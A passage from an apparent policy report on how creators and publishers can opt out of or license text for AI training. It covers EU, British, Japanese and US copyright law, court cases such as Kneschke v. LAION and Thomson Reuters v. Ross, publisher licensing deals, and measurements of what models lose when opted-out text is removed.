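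Platforms could ask site owners whether to block AI crawlers, as Cloudflare has done for new domains since July 2025. Some owners will answer without thinking, but their answers are better evidence of what they want than a default setting they have never seen. Where nobody has asked the owner, developers would be wise to respect the default, because excluding text is easier to reverse than including it, as with disputed Indigenous texts.

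### Opt-in and finer choices

Hutiri and colleagues at Sony AI argue that an opt-out system in effect opts everyone in until they object. Copyright, by contrast, normally requires permission first. An illustrator cannot find every copy of her drawings or track every new developer. Once a developer has trained a model on her drawings, her objection may come too late even for later models, because developers can train those on the first model's output.

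They also dislike having to choose between a plain yes and no. A songwriter might allow schools to use her music but refuse advertisers, and a single track can involve several singers, a producer and a sampled artist who all want different things. If they agree to training, they agree to every later use of the model. The paper therefore proposes a further check when someone uses the model. If a user asked for a song in a particular singer's style, software would check the request against the singer's conditions and proceed only if she had agreed to that kind of use.

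This check seems feasible for requests that name an artist. It would be less effective when a user names nobody, because tracing an output to particular works in the training data is technically difficult, as Hutiri and colleagues acknowledge. Anyone who downloads a model could also run it without the check. And the check would not satisfy a community that wants its stories kept out of the corpus.

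Requiring developers to ask permission before training could be expensive. Even at one cent per document, asking about the 252.6 billion documents that the Olmo 3 team started with would cost about $2.5 billion, roughly 900 times the cost of training the model. Machine-readable permission would avoid most of that expense, and a site can already grant it by writing "train-ai=y". Keller and Thomson let developers decide what to do when a site's preference is unknown. Under an opt-in rule, developers would have to treat "unknown" as a refusal.

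The larger drawback of an opt-in would be the loss of text. At most 2.1% of a vendor's sites use an opt-out that owners have to switch on. Owners would probably be just as slow to switch on an opt-in, unless somebody paid or reminded them. Large publishers would negotiate, but most small sites would drop out of the corpus through their owners' inattention, and smaller languages could be affected most. Supporters of opt-in can reply that developers would then have a reason to ask owners for consent and pay them, and that platforms could ask owners at sign-up. But platforms could also make consent the default, and owners who never opened their settings would then have agreed to AI training without knowing it.

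## What the law makes of an opt-out

Whether a developer may ignore a website's opt-out depends on where it copies the text and where it sells the model. In the European Union, an opt-out in the right form makes it unlawful to copy a work for commercial AI training without a licence. In Japan, the same opt-out has little legal effect by itself. British law requires permission for commercial training even if the owner has not opted out.

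### Two exceptions in EU law

Copyright gives an author or publisher the exclusive right to copy a work, and a developer copies every page it downloads for a corpus. The EU's 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines as any automated analysis of digital text and data that generates information, such as patterns or correlations.

Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as universities and libraries, mine works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. Rightholders cannot opt out of this exception, and a contract term that forbids such mining has no effect. Article 4 lets anyone, including a company, mine lawfully accessible works for any purpose and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. But this second exception does not apply if the rightholder has expressly reserved the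 work "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for content online. A company that wants to mine a reserved work needs a licence.

The EU adopted these rules three years before ChatGPT was released. IAPP's *The EU AI Act and copyrights compliance* notes that legislators may not have fully anticipated how language models would affect copyrighted works online. Some rightholders conclude that Article 4 should not cover generative models, although its definition of mining is broad enough to include them.

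### The AI Act's duty to respect opt-outs

Copyright law applies country by country, so a company that copied a French novel in Texas can argue that EU copyright law never applied to the copying. The AI Act tries to close this gap. Article 53(1)(c) requires anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and to identify and respect Article 4 opt-outs. According to the Act's recitals, this duty applies wherever the training took place.

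The Commission's AI Office enforces the duty. It can fine a company on the same scale as for a missing training summary, and the Commission can order a model off the EU market. But Article 53 gives the novelist no right to compensation. To get compensation, she has to sue under national copyright law, which again raises the question of which country's law applies.

A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, spells out what compliance involves. Signatories promise to use crawlers that obey robots.txt, according to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026). They also promise to obey later versions of robots.txt that the IETF shows to be workable, and other formats that standards bodies adopt or stakeholders agree on at EU level. They agree not to bypass paywalls, to keep known piracy sites out of their crawls and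 to provide a contact for complaints. Meta refused to sign in 2025, but the Act's duty still applies to it.

The Welsh newspaper in the earlier examples is therefore safer with a "Disallow" line than with the new formats. The code clearly obliges signatories to keep their crawlers off pages that robots.txt disallows. It is less clear that they must obey a Content-Usage line, since the IETF has not finished that format.

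The Commission has been trying to settle this with a list of accepted formats. It consulted the public from December 2025 to January 2026 and planned to review the list at least every two years, as IE-Forum's *De Commissie start een consultatie over protocollen* reports. Participants at a first workshop in June could not agree, and the Commission postponed the second. By October there was still no agreed standard, according to Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026).

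Each side rejects the format the other prefers. Many rightholders find robots.txt too crude, and it was never designed to express copyright. Boniface de Champris (2026), in *Copyright & AI*, a post on a technology industry blog, objects to the two formats that have had most of the Commission's attention, TDMRep and refusals embedded in the file itself. He argues that embedded data can be altered, is often stripped out and doesn't reliably show who owns a work. He also complains that the Commission kept technology trade associations out of the workshops. His objection to embedded data is sound, but robots.txt is no better at identifying owners.

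A registry might solve this problem. The Commission is finishing a study of one that would use digital fingerprints, short codes computed from a work's content. A developer could compare the fingerprints of its corpus with those in the registry and find a reserved novel even if the copy came from a pirate site. Short extracts and paraphrases would be harder to find. Registration would have to be optional, because the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, bars countries from requiring authors to register before they can exercise their rights.

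### Kneschke v. LAION

Without an agreed list, courts have had to decide what "machine-readable" means. The best-known case concerns a picture by the German photographer Robert Kneschke, who had licensed it to a stock photo agency. In 2021 the nonprofit LAION downloaded it from the agency's website while building LAION-5B, a free dataset of 5.85 billion image links and descriptions. LAION used software to check whether each picture matched its description, and published the links without the pictures.

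The agency's terms of use were in ordinary English. They barred visitors from using "automated programs, applets, bots or the like" on the site for any purpose, and gave scraping and indexing as examples.

A Hamburg court dismissed Kneschke's claim in September 2024 because it considered LAION's work to be scientific research. It added, in remarks that did not affect the outcome, that an opt-out written in ordinary language could count as machine-readable if software could interpret it. On this view, a photographer could opt out by writing a clear sentence in a site's terms.

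The appeal court disagreed on 10 December 2025. It held that Article 4 also covered LAION's download, and that the agency's terms were not a valid opt-out. According to Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025), the court required a refusal that software could interpret well enough to exclude the content automatically. Kneschke had not shown that software in the second half of 2021 could do this with the agency's terms. The terms also did not mention text and data mining, so a program would have had to work out whether the ban on bots included it.

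Kneschke's side has a decent counterargument, because one of the directive's recitals lists a website's terms and conditions as an example of machine-readable means. The appeal court relied mainly on the notes to the German law that implements the directive, which stress that mining should be able to run automatically.

The court judged the terms by the technology of 2021, so the same sentence might succeed today. Open Future doubts that a court would reach the same result on identical facts from 2025, when language models could read terms of use. Reading them would take little compute compared with training. If a million websites had terms of 5,000 tokens each, a developer would need to process 5 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the number used to pretrain the larger Olmo 3 model.

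The harder problem is interpreting an opt-out. LAION argued that software must be able to find, understand and classify a restriction without the risk of misreading it. Read literally, the agency's ban on bots would exclude search engines, which the agency presumably wanted to allow.

A robots.txt rule against all crawlers would probably have met the appeal court's test. Kneschke would still have lost, because the court agreed that LAION was also doing scientific research, and opt-outs don't apply to such research. It did not matter that companies could use the dataset too. A company that downloads the pictures from LAION's links makes its own copies and needs its own legal basis, usually Article 4. Text corpora differ from LAION's dataset because they normally contain the text itself. If a university could pass on such a corpus freely, the research exception might become a way around opt-outs.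 Creative Commons wants EU law to state that researchers may share their datasets publicly so that others can check their results, which would help science but also make opt-outs easier to get around.

Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog, points out that the appeal court ruled only on the comparison of pictures with descriptions. The court did not decide whether the exception covers training generative models. Kneschke was allowed to appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

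### BoligPortal v. ReData

The Danish housing site BoligPortal refused more clearly, prohibiting scraping or data mining in its data and privacy policy, an ordinary web page. In October 2025, a Danish court held that this was an appropriate way to opt out and granted a preliminary injunction against ReData, a company that had used the site's content. The court in effect treated any refusal publicly accessible online as machine-readable.

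On 12 May 2026 the Eastern High Court lifted the injunction. According to *BoligPortal A/S v. ReData A/S*, a summary of the judgment, an opt-out counts only if the automated processes typically used in scraping recognise it and refrain from using the content. BoligPortal's policy failed this test. A further appeal is pending. The outcome depended on the same words in Article 4, although the dispute was not about AI training.

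The Danish test resembles the Hamburg court's, but the two could produce different results as technology improves. The Hamburg court asked what software was able to interpret at the time. If Danish courts instead look at what scrapers typically do, a plain-language refusal will remain ineffective as long as developers choose not to build scrapers that read policies. A developer with an excellent language model could then benefit from using a primitive crawler. But the Danish approach is more predictable, since a small company can check a robots.txt file more easily than it can interpret a million privacy policies.

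A court in Amsterdam held in 2024 that automated systems must be able to detect and process an opt-out, although the law doesn't prescribe one format. A website owner in the EU should therefore not rely on its terms of use alone.

### Like Company v. Google

The EU Court of Justice, which has the final word on what the directive means, has its first generative AI case in *Like Company v. Google* (C-250/25). Like Company, which runs a Hungarian website about Lake Balaton, published an article in July 2023 about a singer's wish to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. A user later asked Google's Gemini chatbot to summarise it. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), the answer gave the dimensions of a special pool and described critics' objections, none of which was in the article.

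Like Company sued under the press publishers' right, a separate right that the directive gives publishers established in the EU over the online use of their publications. The Welsh newspaper could not bring this claim, though it would still have copyright. The Hungarian court sent the Court of Justice four questions. Two are about whether training a model on press articles counts as reproducing them and, if so, whether the mining exception permits it. The other two are about whether a chatbot's answers can infringe the publisher's rights to control copying and public access.

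The Court heard the case on 10 March 2026. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, delivered his opinion on 3 November. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026) summarises the opinion. He recommended that the judges not answer the questions about training. Nothing indicated that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and in his view training is not an "online use" of them anyway.

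Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, nevertheless gives a provisional view that the mining exception generally permits training. He also tests this reading against an international rule that copyright exceptions must be limited to special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work and must not unreasonably harm the rightholder. He concludes that the rule does not require a narrower reading.

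The opinion is also relevant to copies made before an opt-out. Suppose a newspaper opts out in 2026 and a developer still holds its pages from 2024. The developer could argue that it copied them lawfully and may keep them while its mining continues. But Szpunar considers that using works for training involves reproducing them, so the newspaper could argue that the developer needs a new legal basis for each new training run and must respect the opt-out. The newspaper's argument seems stronger, at least for future models.

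Szpunar proposes that publishers have no monopoly on the facts in their articles. A chatbot's answer may infringe if the chatbot bypassed an effective technical barrier, such as a paywall, or if the answer recognisably reuses the article's form of expression, so that the user no longer needs the original. Rijo reports that Gemini's invented pool probably does not meet this test. Szpunar also rejects Google's argument that publishers who put articles online for free implicitly license chatbots to reuse them.

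Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that the opinion assumes publishers can bargain with a company like Google, though no competition authority has found that they can. By contrast, the European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, warns in its *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* that a rash decision could push Europe towards licensed AI services from foreign multinationals without settling whether creators consent or how they share the revenue.

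The opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule. If they follow it, they will not decide the training questions, and national courts will keep disagreeing about what a machine-readable opt-out is. The next chance to settle those questions could come from Germany, if Kneschke appeals and the Federal Court of Justice asks for guidance.

### Britain, Australia and Japan

Britain considered copying the EU's approach. Since 2014 its copyright law has allowed text and data mining without permission only for non-commercial research, so a company that trains a commercial model in Britain needs licences. In December 2024 the government proposed an exception for commercial training, with an opt-out for rightholders and more disclosure by developers. More than 11,500 people and organisations responded. Of those who used the online form, 88% wanted developers to need a licence in every case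 and 3% supported the government's proposal. In March 2026 the government said it no longer had a preferred option.

The existing law therefore remains, and on paper it gives the Welsh newspaper more protection than EU law does, because the newspaper doesn't have to post an opt-out. In practice, a developer can avoid that law by copying and training in a country with looser rules. Britain also has no equivalent of the AI Act's duty, which applies wherever a company trains the model.

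Australia has no general exception for text and data mining. Its Productivity Commission, an advisory body, raised the idea of one in 2025, and the government ruled it out that October after protests from writers, musicians and news companies. The government asked its advisers to examine licensing instead, including a paid collective scheme. Such a scheme could pay authors, but depending on its design, it might give them less power to refuse use of their work.

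Japan, by contrast, has gone furthest in permitting training on copyrighted works. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has let anyone, including companies, use works for data analysis and other purposes that don't involve enjoying what the works express. The exception covers training a model to learn general patterns of language, but it may not cover training one to reproduce a particular novelist's expression.

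The Japanese exception has no opt-out, but it does not apply where the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests. Under 2024 guidance from Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs, robots.txt can matter to this test. If a newspaper blocks AI crawlers and sells, or seems likely to sell, its archive as a database for analysis, a developer that gets round the block may lose the protection of the exception. Blocking crawlers probably would not have this effect for a family that just wants its blog left alone, because it has no such product to sell.

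*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief that Meta funded, defends the EU's opt-out as a compromise between the AI industry and creators, provided that it uses standard formats. Biga warns that countries with stricter rules may be unable to build models that understand their own languages and cultures. Copyright still applies to what a model produces even where the law allows free use in training, as Biga points out, but this is little help to someone who objects to the training itself.

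The EU may change its rule. In March 2026 the European Parliament called the existing framework insufficient. The Commission is now reviewing the directive, and consulted on possible copyright measures until 3 November.

### Who cannot opt out

Only a rightholder can make a reservation under Article 4. The clan whose winter story a linguist recorded in 1968 probably owns no copyright in the transcript, so its refusal would have no force under this rule. It could ask the university to opt out, but the university would decide. If the copyright had expired, even the university could not make a binding reservation, because nobody needs permission to copy a work in the public domain. Te Hiku Media is better placed because it can reserve any recordings in which it holds the rights, though not the Māori language itself.

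The research exception fits even less well with Indigenous data sovereignty, which grew partly out of complaints about outside researchers. Article 3 gives research organisations the freest access, and even a community that holds copyright cannot use that copyright to refuse them. A university may still need consent under its own ethics rules, but copyright law does not require it.

Data protection law may offer some people another route. Draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, advise developers to avoid websites that block scraping with robots.txt or similar means. *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt* (Rijo, 2026) describes this as one of several steps for collecting less personal data. The advice could give a refusal weight even if the person described on a page owns no copyright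 in it. But the guidelines would not help the clan with its story, because the elder has died.

An opt-out also gives a rightholder no influence over the finished model. Szpunar himself remarks that intellectual property law can address only a small fraction of AI's consequences. A developer that respects the Welsh newspaper's refusal has no duty to consult the paper about which filters to use, how well the model writes Welsh or what the model outputs about the town. The newspaper could ask for conditions on these matters in a licence, but the developer is free to do without its articles.

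## Publishers' lawsuits and licensing deals

A newspaper can set conditions on the use of its text only if the developer needs a licence. In the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, whether the developer needs one depends on fair use, the doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted works without permission or payment. American law has no opt-out for AI training, so if a court finds that a developer's copying is fair use, the owner cannot use copyright to refuse it.

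### The fair use test

A judge deciding whether copying is fair use weighs four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the work's market. The first factor is more likely to favor the defendant if the use is transformative, meaning it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original. Google, for example, scanned millions of library books without permission and won in court because it used them to build a search tool that showed readers only snippets.

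The fourth fair use factor, harm to the market for the work, is fairly simple to apply when a copy replaces a sale. If a chatbot gives out a novel's chapters on request, some readers will not buy the novel. The factor is harder to apply when a developer trains a model on a gardening magazine's archive and the magazine loses no readers, only the fee it could have charged the developer. Counting that fee as harm is circular, because the developer owed a fee only if its copying wasn't fair use. By the same logic, a reviewer who quotes two lines of a poem harms the market for licences to quote poems. But publishers do now sell training licences, and they could lose much of that income if a court ignored the fee.

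In 1994 the federal appeals court in New York ruled against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles. The court counted lost licence fees as harm to publishers only where a licensing market was traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. Publishers already sold photocopying licences through a clearing house. On this reasoning, every training licence that a publisher sells strengthens the case against developers that don't pay.

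### Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta

In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco ruled, two days apart, on the use of books to train language models. The first ruling, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, concerned more than seven million copies that Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries, as well as print books that it later bought, cut from their bindings and scanned. Judge William Alsup held that training on books and scanning purchased copies were fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. He compared the authors' complaint that training would produce competing books to a complaint that teaching children to write well would do the same. He also held that copyright law does not entitle authors to a market in training licences.

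Under this ruling, an author has almost no power to refuse the use of her novel for training, because a developer can buy a second-hand copy and scan it.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer and rejected as circular the argument that lost licence fees counted as harm. But he wrote that training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. He was more interested in market dilution, in which a model floods the market with cheap books that don't copy any author's work but still take readers from human authors. He thought writers of ordinary romance and spy novels might suffer most. He considered teaching schoolchildren a poor comparison for training a model, because no child can turn out endless competing books. The 13 authors who sued lost because they presented almost no evidence of dilution, and the ruling binds only them.

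Dilution is a better argument for paying authors than for letting them keep their books out of training data. If Meta had left out one spy novelist's books, the model could still have produced spy novels, and she would have faced the same competition.

### What the Bartz settlement paid for

The piracy finding left Anthropic facing a trial over damages. US law lets a copyright owner claim between $750 and $150,000 per work without proving any loss, so a class action over hundreds of thousands of books could have ruined the company. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the court gave final approval in July 2026.

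Anthropic's settlement covers about 482,000 works and pays roughly $3,100 for each before lawyers' fees. For most trade books, the author and publisher split the money equally by default. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files but did not have to retrain or withdraw any model. The authors gave up claims over past copying but did not license future training.

If Anthropic had bought the same books at, say, $20 each, it would have spent less than $10 million, plus the cost of scanning. The settlement therefore gives other developers a strong reason to obtain books lawfully but much less reason to ask authors for permission.

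Many authors also received nothing, because the class included only books registered with the US Copyright Office by certain deadlines. This left out a large share of the seven million copies. Registration is likely to matter in later cases too. The small Welsh-language newspaper from earlier examples could sue in the United States over copying there, but without timely registration it could claim only losses it could prove, which might amount to a very small fee.

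### Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence

The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, was the first federal appeals court to rule on AI training, and it sided with the copyright owner. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. Ross Intelligence, a startup, built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from judgments. Judge Montgomery-Reeves's opinion for the court, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), describes how Ross trained the search engine.

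A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos for Ross. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from judgments, which the writers marked as great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers based many of the questions on Westlaw headnotes, and the passages they marked "great" were most often the ones Westlaw had linked to those headnotes. Ross used the memos to train its system to match legal questions with the passages that answer them. The ruling concerns 2,243 headnotes.

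Ross argued that its users never saw a headnote. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the opinion, the court accepted that this "arguably" made a slight difference but looked at the purpose of the finished product. Ross, like Westlaw, used headnotes to help people find the relevant law, which made the use "minimally transformative, at best". Ross also cited earlier cases in which courts let programmers copy software code because they had no other way to make their programs work with it. But Ross could have written its questions from the ten million judgments it already held, and the court wrote that "ease is not a justification for copying".

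The Third Circuit was stricter than the trial court on how much Ross had taken. Tech Policy Press explains that the trial judge had decided that factor for Ross because Ross never published the headnotes. On appeal, Ross pointed out that it had used less than 0.1% of Westlaw's headnotes, but the Third Circuit replied that each headnote was a complete work and that Ross had not needed any of them.

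On the fourth factor, Ross lost mainly because it was building a substitute for Westlaw. It had advertised against Westlaw, and some law firms had switched. According to Mills, the court also found that the market for licensing headnotes to train AI "is rapidly developing", and did not require Thomson Reuters to show that it had sold any such licences. The trial judge, Bibas (2025), had taken a similar view of data for training legal AI.

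This reasoning could help owners who want to keep their work out of training data. Thomson Reuters used the headnotes to train its own search tool, and Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide* reports that it told the court it had refused Ross a licence. If a court can find harm to a market in which the owner chooses not to sell, an author can protect her work without offering it for sale.

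However, Mills goes too far in concluding that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists. The judges considered a direct competitor that used the headnotes for nearly the same purpose as their owner, and they did not decide whether training would be fair use without those facts. They called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and stressed that Ross's system was not generative AI, since it only returned passages from existing judgments.

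That difference could help either side in a case about a chatbot. A general-purpose model drafts emails, writes code and answers questions about the news, so its developer can argue it has no single purpose that matches a newspaper's. A publisher can reply that Ross's users never saw a headnote, whereas a chatbot can produce text that people read instead of the original. Publishers of specialised reference works probably have the most to gain from the ruling, because developers now sell AI tools for lawyers and doctors that compete directly with those works.

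Groups that represent creators disagree about the decision. Madigan (2026) of the Copyright Alliance, which speaks for rightholders, welcomes its fair use reasoning in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes the decision as a disservice to fair use and objects to its treatment of merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be put in only a few ways. A headnote that closely follows a judge's statement of the law is an obvious candidate for that rule. *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025) had earlier criticized the trial judge for barely explaining why Ross's copying differed from the scanning that courts allowed in the Google Books case. The Third Circuit later explained that Google's tool could send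 readers to buy the books, while Ross wanted lawyers to leave Westlaw.

### New York Times v. OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and its case is now one of more than a dozen grouped before Judge Sidney Stein in New York. According to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026), the publishers are suing over 10.8 million works. At the statutory minimum of $750 per work, damages would come to $8.1 billion if every work counted separately, although a court may treat a whole newspaper issue as one work.

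Both sides have asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI infringed copyright when it copied their works for training, some of them from pirate sources, and that ChatGPT's answers can also infringe. OpenAI replies that training is fair use and that ChatGPT's answers do not infringe. The last briefs were due on 6 November 2026, after which Stein was to schedule oral argument.

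Albanese (2026), in *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, counts 52 briefs sent to the court by outsiders, with 26 supporting the plaintiffs, 18 supporting OpenAI and eight supporting neither. OpenAI's supporters include library associations, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Authors Alliance, so there are people who care about books on both sides. Rijo reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, considers the training probably fair, but not ChatGPT's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in its answers.

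On 4 September the US Justice Department supported OpenAI by filing a statement that urged Stein to find that training on copyrighted works is fair use. Judges often take such statements seriously but do not have to follow them. Ross also pointed the Third Circuit to a Justice Department statement, and Thomson Reuters replied that the statement did not support Ross's defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. Ross lost its appeal soon afterwards.

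Stein does not have to follow the Third Circuit either, because New York is in a different circuit, but he is bound by the Texaco decision. The growth of AI licensing since 2023 may therefore count for more in his court than it did in San Francisco. However, the plaintiffs' evidence of dilution has become weaker. In October Stein struck a study suggesting that AI-written books were displacing human ones, after OpenAI complained that the study's author had not disclosed a funding conflict. The author denies any conflict, but the plaintiffs did not oppose OpenAI's request to strike the study.

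Besides money, the Times's original complaint sought the destruction of models and training sets that contain its work. Such an order would achieve exclusion, and it is hard to think of another legal remedy that could. A judge might well hesitate to grant it, because it would also destroy what the models had learned from other sources. If Stein awarded only damages, OpenAI could pay and keep its models.

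Some publishers now challenge how developers obtain text. Mills reports that Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic on 19 October, alleging that it broke their sites' terms of service and bypassed technical protections. Such claims could succeed even if training itself is fair use, as the piracy claim did in *Bartz*. They are stronger for sites with a real barrier, such as a paywall. In December 2025 Stein rejected a similar claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that relied on robots.txt, because the file is only a request and does not block crawlers.

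### What a licence contains

Publishers and developers keep most of their contracts secret. The terms below come from announcements, filings and press reports.

| Term | Example | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee | News Corp and OpenAI (2024): reportedly more than $250 million over five years, partly as credit for OpenAI's services | Payment |
| Fee that varies with use | Dotdash Meredith and OpenAI (2024): a variable payment on top of a fixed one | Payment |
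| Archive access | Associated Press and OpenAI (2023): part of the agency's text archive | What the model can learn |
| Display with links | Axel Springer and OpenAI (2023): summaries of its articles in ChatGPT, with links to the originals | Payment, through visits to the site, and which sources users see |
| Training rights | New York Times and Amazon (2025): use of articles to train Amazon's models, as well as display | Payment, in return for giving up exclusion |
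| Duration | HarperCollins and an AI company, reportedly Microsoft (2024): three years | Payment, and exclusion from later training |
| Limit on copying in answers | The same HarperCollins deal: no more than 200 consecutive words or 5% of a book | A narrow part of the model's behaviour |

The end of a licence has less effect on training than on display. A developer can stop showing articles the day after a display licence ends. The end of a training licence may bar the developer from using the text for new models, but it leaves the existing model's weights unchanged. The French news agency AFP avoided this problem in its 2025 deal with the developer Mistral, which paid for its assistant to consult AFP's stories when answering questions but could not train on them. Mistral's chief executive compared the stories to a module that the company could unplug when the contract ended.

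Links in chatbot answers affect publishers' income more than the model. A reader who follows a link may see an advertisement or subscribe, but many people will be satisfied with the summary. A publisher mainly worried about losing readers to chatbots therefore needs to know how often users click, and a contract could require the developer to report it.

### Does any deal give a publisher a say over behaviour?

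No publicly known deal between a publisher and a large AI developer gives the publisher a say over the model's values, such as the stances it takes on disputed questions. None lets the publisher approve the filters, the mix of training text or the post-training guidelines. A secret contract might include such terms, but a publisher that had won them would have good reason to publicize them.

A few terms come closer than the rest to giving publishers influence over the model. When News Corp announced its deal, it said it would share journalistic expertise to help bring high standards to OpenAI's products, but OpenAI can ignore this advice. OpenAI also offered publishers priority placement in ChatGPT's answers, according to a sales presentation that Adweek obtained in 2024. Priority placement could change which newspaper a user reads about an election, but it would not change the model's own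 stance.

In a lawsuit brought by music publishers, Anthropic agreed in January 2025 to keep the safeguards that stop Claude from reproducing song lyrics and to apply them to new models. If the publishers report a failure, Anthropic has to investigate and respond. The agreement gives outsiders a continuing role in checking a model's output, but it covers only the copying of lyrics.

Publishers could ask for similar checks on accuracy. A contract might require the developer to test a sample of answers every month and pay more if over 2% of them attributed false claims to the newspaper. This would be much easier to enforce than a general promise to respect good journalism. RNZ's agreement to share recordings with Te Hiku Media already includes a review of how well the resulting speech tools handle Māori dialects. But Te Hiku wanted better dialect recognition anyway, while a large developer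 could avoid accuracy checks by using other newspapers.

There is also a case against giving publishers more influence, because terms about political stance would let whoever owned a useful archive shape the answers that everyone else receives. If News Corp bargained for a say in how ChatGPT discusses Australian politics, for example, a reader in Sydney who distrusts its papers might be alarmed. Terms about misquotation or copying seem safe enough.

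### Who gets paid

Large publishers with big archives have received most of the known licensing money. A developer can get decades of text from several well-known papers through one negotiation with News Corp. Negotiating with a hundred small papers would take far more legal work and might produce less text. Large publishers can also afford to sue, which makes their demands more credible. The New York Times spent $10.8 million on its AI litigation in 2024. Small outlets can join the collective schemes described earlier, but the Yahoo deal does not cover pretraining.

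Publishers differ in how much licensing income they pass on to writers. HarperCollins offered $5,000 per book, split equally with the author, and asked each author's permission first. Le Monde agreed to pass a quarter of its OpenAI income to its journalists. Academics who had published with Taylor & Francis complained in 2024 that it had licensed their work to Microsoft without asking them or letting them opt out. Reddit told investors that year that it had signed data licences worth $203 million, for text that its users had written without pay. In both cases, the company agreed to the use on the writers' behalf, so licensing made it harder for them to keep their work out of AI training.

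A general duty to buy licences would favour the richest developers. At roughly 100,000 words a book, the HarperCollins price is about 5 cents a word. Paying that rate for the 5.5 trillion tokens used to pretrain the larger Olmo 3 model would cost around $200 billion. Web pages would sell for far less than books, but even at a ten-thousandth of that rate, the licences would cost about $20 million, some seven times the model's entire training cost.

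Open projects that could afford licences would still have difficulty sharing the licensed text. The Allen Institute for AI publishes its training data so that other researchers can inspect and reuse it, but a publisher that sells licences is unlikely to let one customer give the text to everybody. An open project could train on licensed text without releasing it, but outsiders would then be less able to check what the model was trained on.

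Chhabria dismissed the argument that a duty to pay would stop AI development. He expected companies that hope to earn billions from their models to find a way to pay for the books they need. This is a good answer to Meta, but it does not help the Swiss universities behind Apertus, which have no comparable income.

### Would payment sustain reliable reporting?

Publishers argue that the public has a stake in these fees. In their brief to Stein, quoted by Albanese, the Association of American Publishers and three other bodies say that unpaid copying transfers value from those who paid for the work to an industry that "neither incurred the costs nor assumed the risks". A local paper may spend weeks investigating a hospital. If a chatbot then answers readers' questions about the investigation and nobody visits the paper's site, the paper has less money for the next one. Developers would eventually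 suffer too, because their models rely on reporting for information about new events.

One reply is that copyright does not cover the facts in the story. A rival paper can report the hospital's failures in its own words without paying, and so can a chatbot. Newspapers have always had to accept this, but rewriting a story used to take a rival's reporter several hours, and a model can now do it in seconds.

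The sums are also small compared with the cost of a newsroom. Amazon reportedly pays the New York Times between $20 million and $25 million a year, about 1% of the paper's revenue. The published terms of such deals do not require publishers to spend the money on reporters, and it may go to shareholders instead. A fee for old articles also rewards work that the paper has already paid for. If the aim is to support new reporting, paying to use current articles in AI answers seems better than paying to train on an archive. It is also more closely tied to the practice that is drawing readers away from publishers.

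Voluntary licensing deals may raise too little money for good reporting, even if every AI developer values it. If one developer's licence fees help pay for an investigation into a hospital, other sites will repeat the findings, and competing developers can get them there for free. Each developer therefore has some reason to let the others pay.

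## What models lose when text is withheld

The price a publisher can charge a developer depends partly on how much worse the developer's model would be without the publisher's text. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this loss when websites opt out. Their "data compliance gap" is the difference in performance between a model trained on all the collected text and one trained only on text whose sources have not opted out. The gap varies with the subject of the test, the size of the model and the length of training.

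### Two ways to measure the gap

The exact way to measure what a model loses is to train two otherwise identical models from scratch, one on the full corpus and the other on the same corpus without the sites that have opted out. Another method uses less compute. Researchers train one model only on compliant text, copy it near the end of pretraining, and then finish training both copies, adding the withheld text for only one. This gives only an approximation, because text may affect a model differently when it is added late in training.

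Fan and colleagues used FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages drawn from Common Crawl. They removed every site whose robots.txt file blocked AI crawlers such as GPTBot as of January 2025, which cut the number of tokens by 8%. They then trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens from each version and gave both models ten standard tests of knowledge and common sense. The model trained on the full version averaged 42.5, and the one trained on the filtered version averaged 42.8. A third model, trained after they also removed 1,158 news publishers, or about another 4% of the corpus, averaged 42.6.

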